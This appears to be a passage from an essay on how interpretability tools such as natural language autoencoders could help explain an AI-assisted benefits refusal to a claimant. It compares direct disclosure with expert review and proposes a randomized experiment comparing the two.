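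Other accurate accounts would help her much less. If the letter said the model had linked her file with dishonesty, she would have good reason to be angry, but no document could prove her honest. If it said the model had inferred her native language, she could say whether that was correct, but the inference would matter mainly as a sign of discrimination, and she would need evidence that it had affected the result.

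Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding a model's internals could make the reasons for its outputs easier to obtain, and so help enforce the right to an explanation under the GDPR. They give the idea only a couple of sentences in a long review and propose no method. Natural language autoencoders, which appeared sixteen months later, are a candidate method for one step, turning the numbers inside a model into words.

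A model's internals may also reveal inferences that people couldn't get by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. Its activations evidently contained clues that it couldn't report when asked. A refused applicant might want to know about such an inference, but a letter based on the model's stated reasons would omit it. The advantage may shrink as models improve, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 identified the languages far better from the text alone.

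Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research should count as successful when it enables decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They assess this by how precisely researchers specify an action and how well the action has been tested. Telling Rosa that the model represented her as employed scores well on the first measure, because it is clear what she should do next, but has no score on the second, because nobody has tried it.

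They also insist that an explanation can be faithful without being understandable, and that finding out whether explanations improve people's decisions usually takes experiments on people. Their table of useful outputs has separate rows for developers, engineers who deploy models, professionals, end users, and policymakers and auditors, but no row for the person a decision is about. The closest is the end user, who can "trust or override output", but Rosa can't override anything and has to persuade a reviewer instead.

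### Telling the claimant directly or going through an expert

The agency could simply give Rosa the descriptions. This would be quick, and no official could leave out the embarrassing parts. She also knows her own life better than an analyst does, so she might spot a mistake the analyst would miss, as the man using the 2024 chatbot dashboard saw at once that it had his gender wrong.

The descriptions would be impractical to use because of their length alone. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a file of ten thousand tokens at a single layer would produce about five million. Even a short selection would mix true themes with invented details, and Rosa would have no way to tell them apart. She could check whether a claim about her circumstances was true, but not whether it was ever present in the model's activations. Many contradictory descriptions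 would be little better than the complex formulas that the CJEU has ruled out as explanations.

An expert could do the sorting first. She would read the descriptions for recurring themes, turn each theme into a guess about the decision, and test the guesses by changing the file and running the model again. She would then write to Rosa only about those that survived:

"The system treated the rota dated 3 March as evidence of a paid job. When we added that the shifts were unpaid, it recommended approval. If you were not in paid work, please send your tax record or a letter from the food bank."

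Rosa or the reviewer can check every sentence in this letter without knowing what an activation is. The expert would need to understand benefits rules as well as neural networks. The lawyers interviewed by State and colleagues struggled with much simpler charts, and an engineer might not realise that availability for work was a separate ground for refusal.

An expert who handled many files could also find faults that no single claimant could see. If the model repeatedly misclassified volunteers as employees, the agency could correct all their cases together, including those of people who never complained. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), an early critique of the right to an explanation, argues that the right puts a heavy burden on individuals and that few are likely to use it. An expert who started from the agency's files would remove much of that burden.

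The arrangement gives the expert a lot of power. An expert employed by the agency could choose to test only the guesses that were unlikely to embarrass it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that organisations can use selective transparency to mislead people. Šekrst and Geld fear that regulators will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof that nothing was wrong. If the expert found no sign of a mistake about employment, the agency might present that as evidence against Rosa, even though the expert might only have read the wrong layer. An independent expert would be safer if the agency had to give her access to the model and Rosa could still raise errors the expert had missed.

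### An experiment that could compare them

To test both routes, researchers could build a benefits system around an open language model, so that they had full access to its activations. They would collect files that the model misreads in known ways, such as treating volunteering as a job, and confirm that correcting the misreading changes the recommendation. They would also need files that the model correctly refuses. They would ask each participant to play one claimant, provide that claimant's file and some proof of the claimant's circumstances, and randomly assign the participant to one of four groups.

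| Group | What participants receive with the refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | The rule applied and a copy of the file |
| Direct disclosure | The same, plus a selection of unedited descriptions of activations |
| Expert with internals | The same as the first group, plus claims an expert found using descriptions and reruns |
| Expert without internals | The same as the first group, plus claims an expert found using only the file and reruns |

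The last group is essential. If its members did as well as those whose expert could see the model's internals, the benefit would come from the expert and the reruns, and agencies could avoid the expense of reading activations. The results of *Would this change your answer?* make that outcome quite likely. Both kinds of expert should get the same time for each file, and neither should know which refusals are wrong.

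Participants would first rate how well they understood the decision, then predict what the system would do if particular facts in the file changed. After that they could appeal, choosing their own evidence and writing their own reasons. Benefits officers would decide each appeal without knowing the participant's group. The main result would be the share of wrong refusals that the officers reversed, reported alongside the share of correct refusals that participants challenged, because a letter that merely encouraged everyone to appeal would raise both.

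Detecting a rise in reversals from 30% to 40% would take about 350 people per group, using the usual standards of statistical reliability. If the experiment included as many correct refusals as wrong ones, it would need 2,800 participants. They should include people who have claimed benefits and people without a degree, since the job-seekers in Schmude and colleagues' group study had the most trouble with explanations designed for novices.

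The researchers should also plant some false claims in the direct disclosures and in the material given to the experts, such as a claim that the model had relied on a criminal record it never used. Counting how many of these claims appear in the appeals would show whether experts filter them out or only make them sound more convincing.
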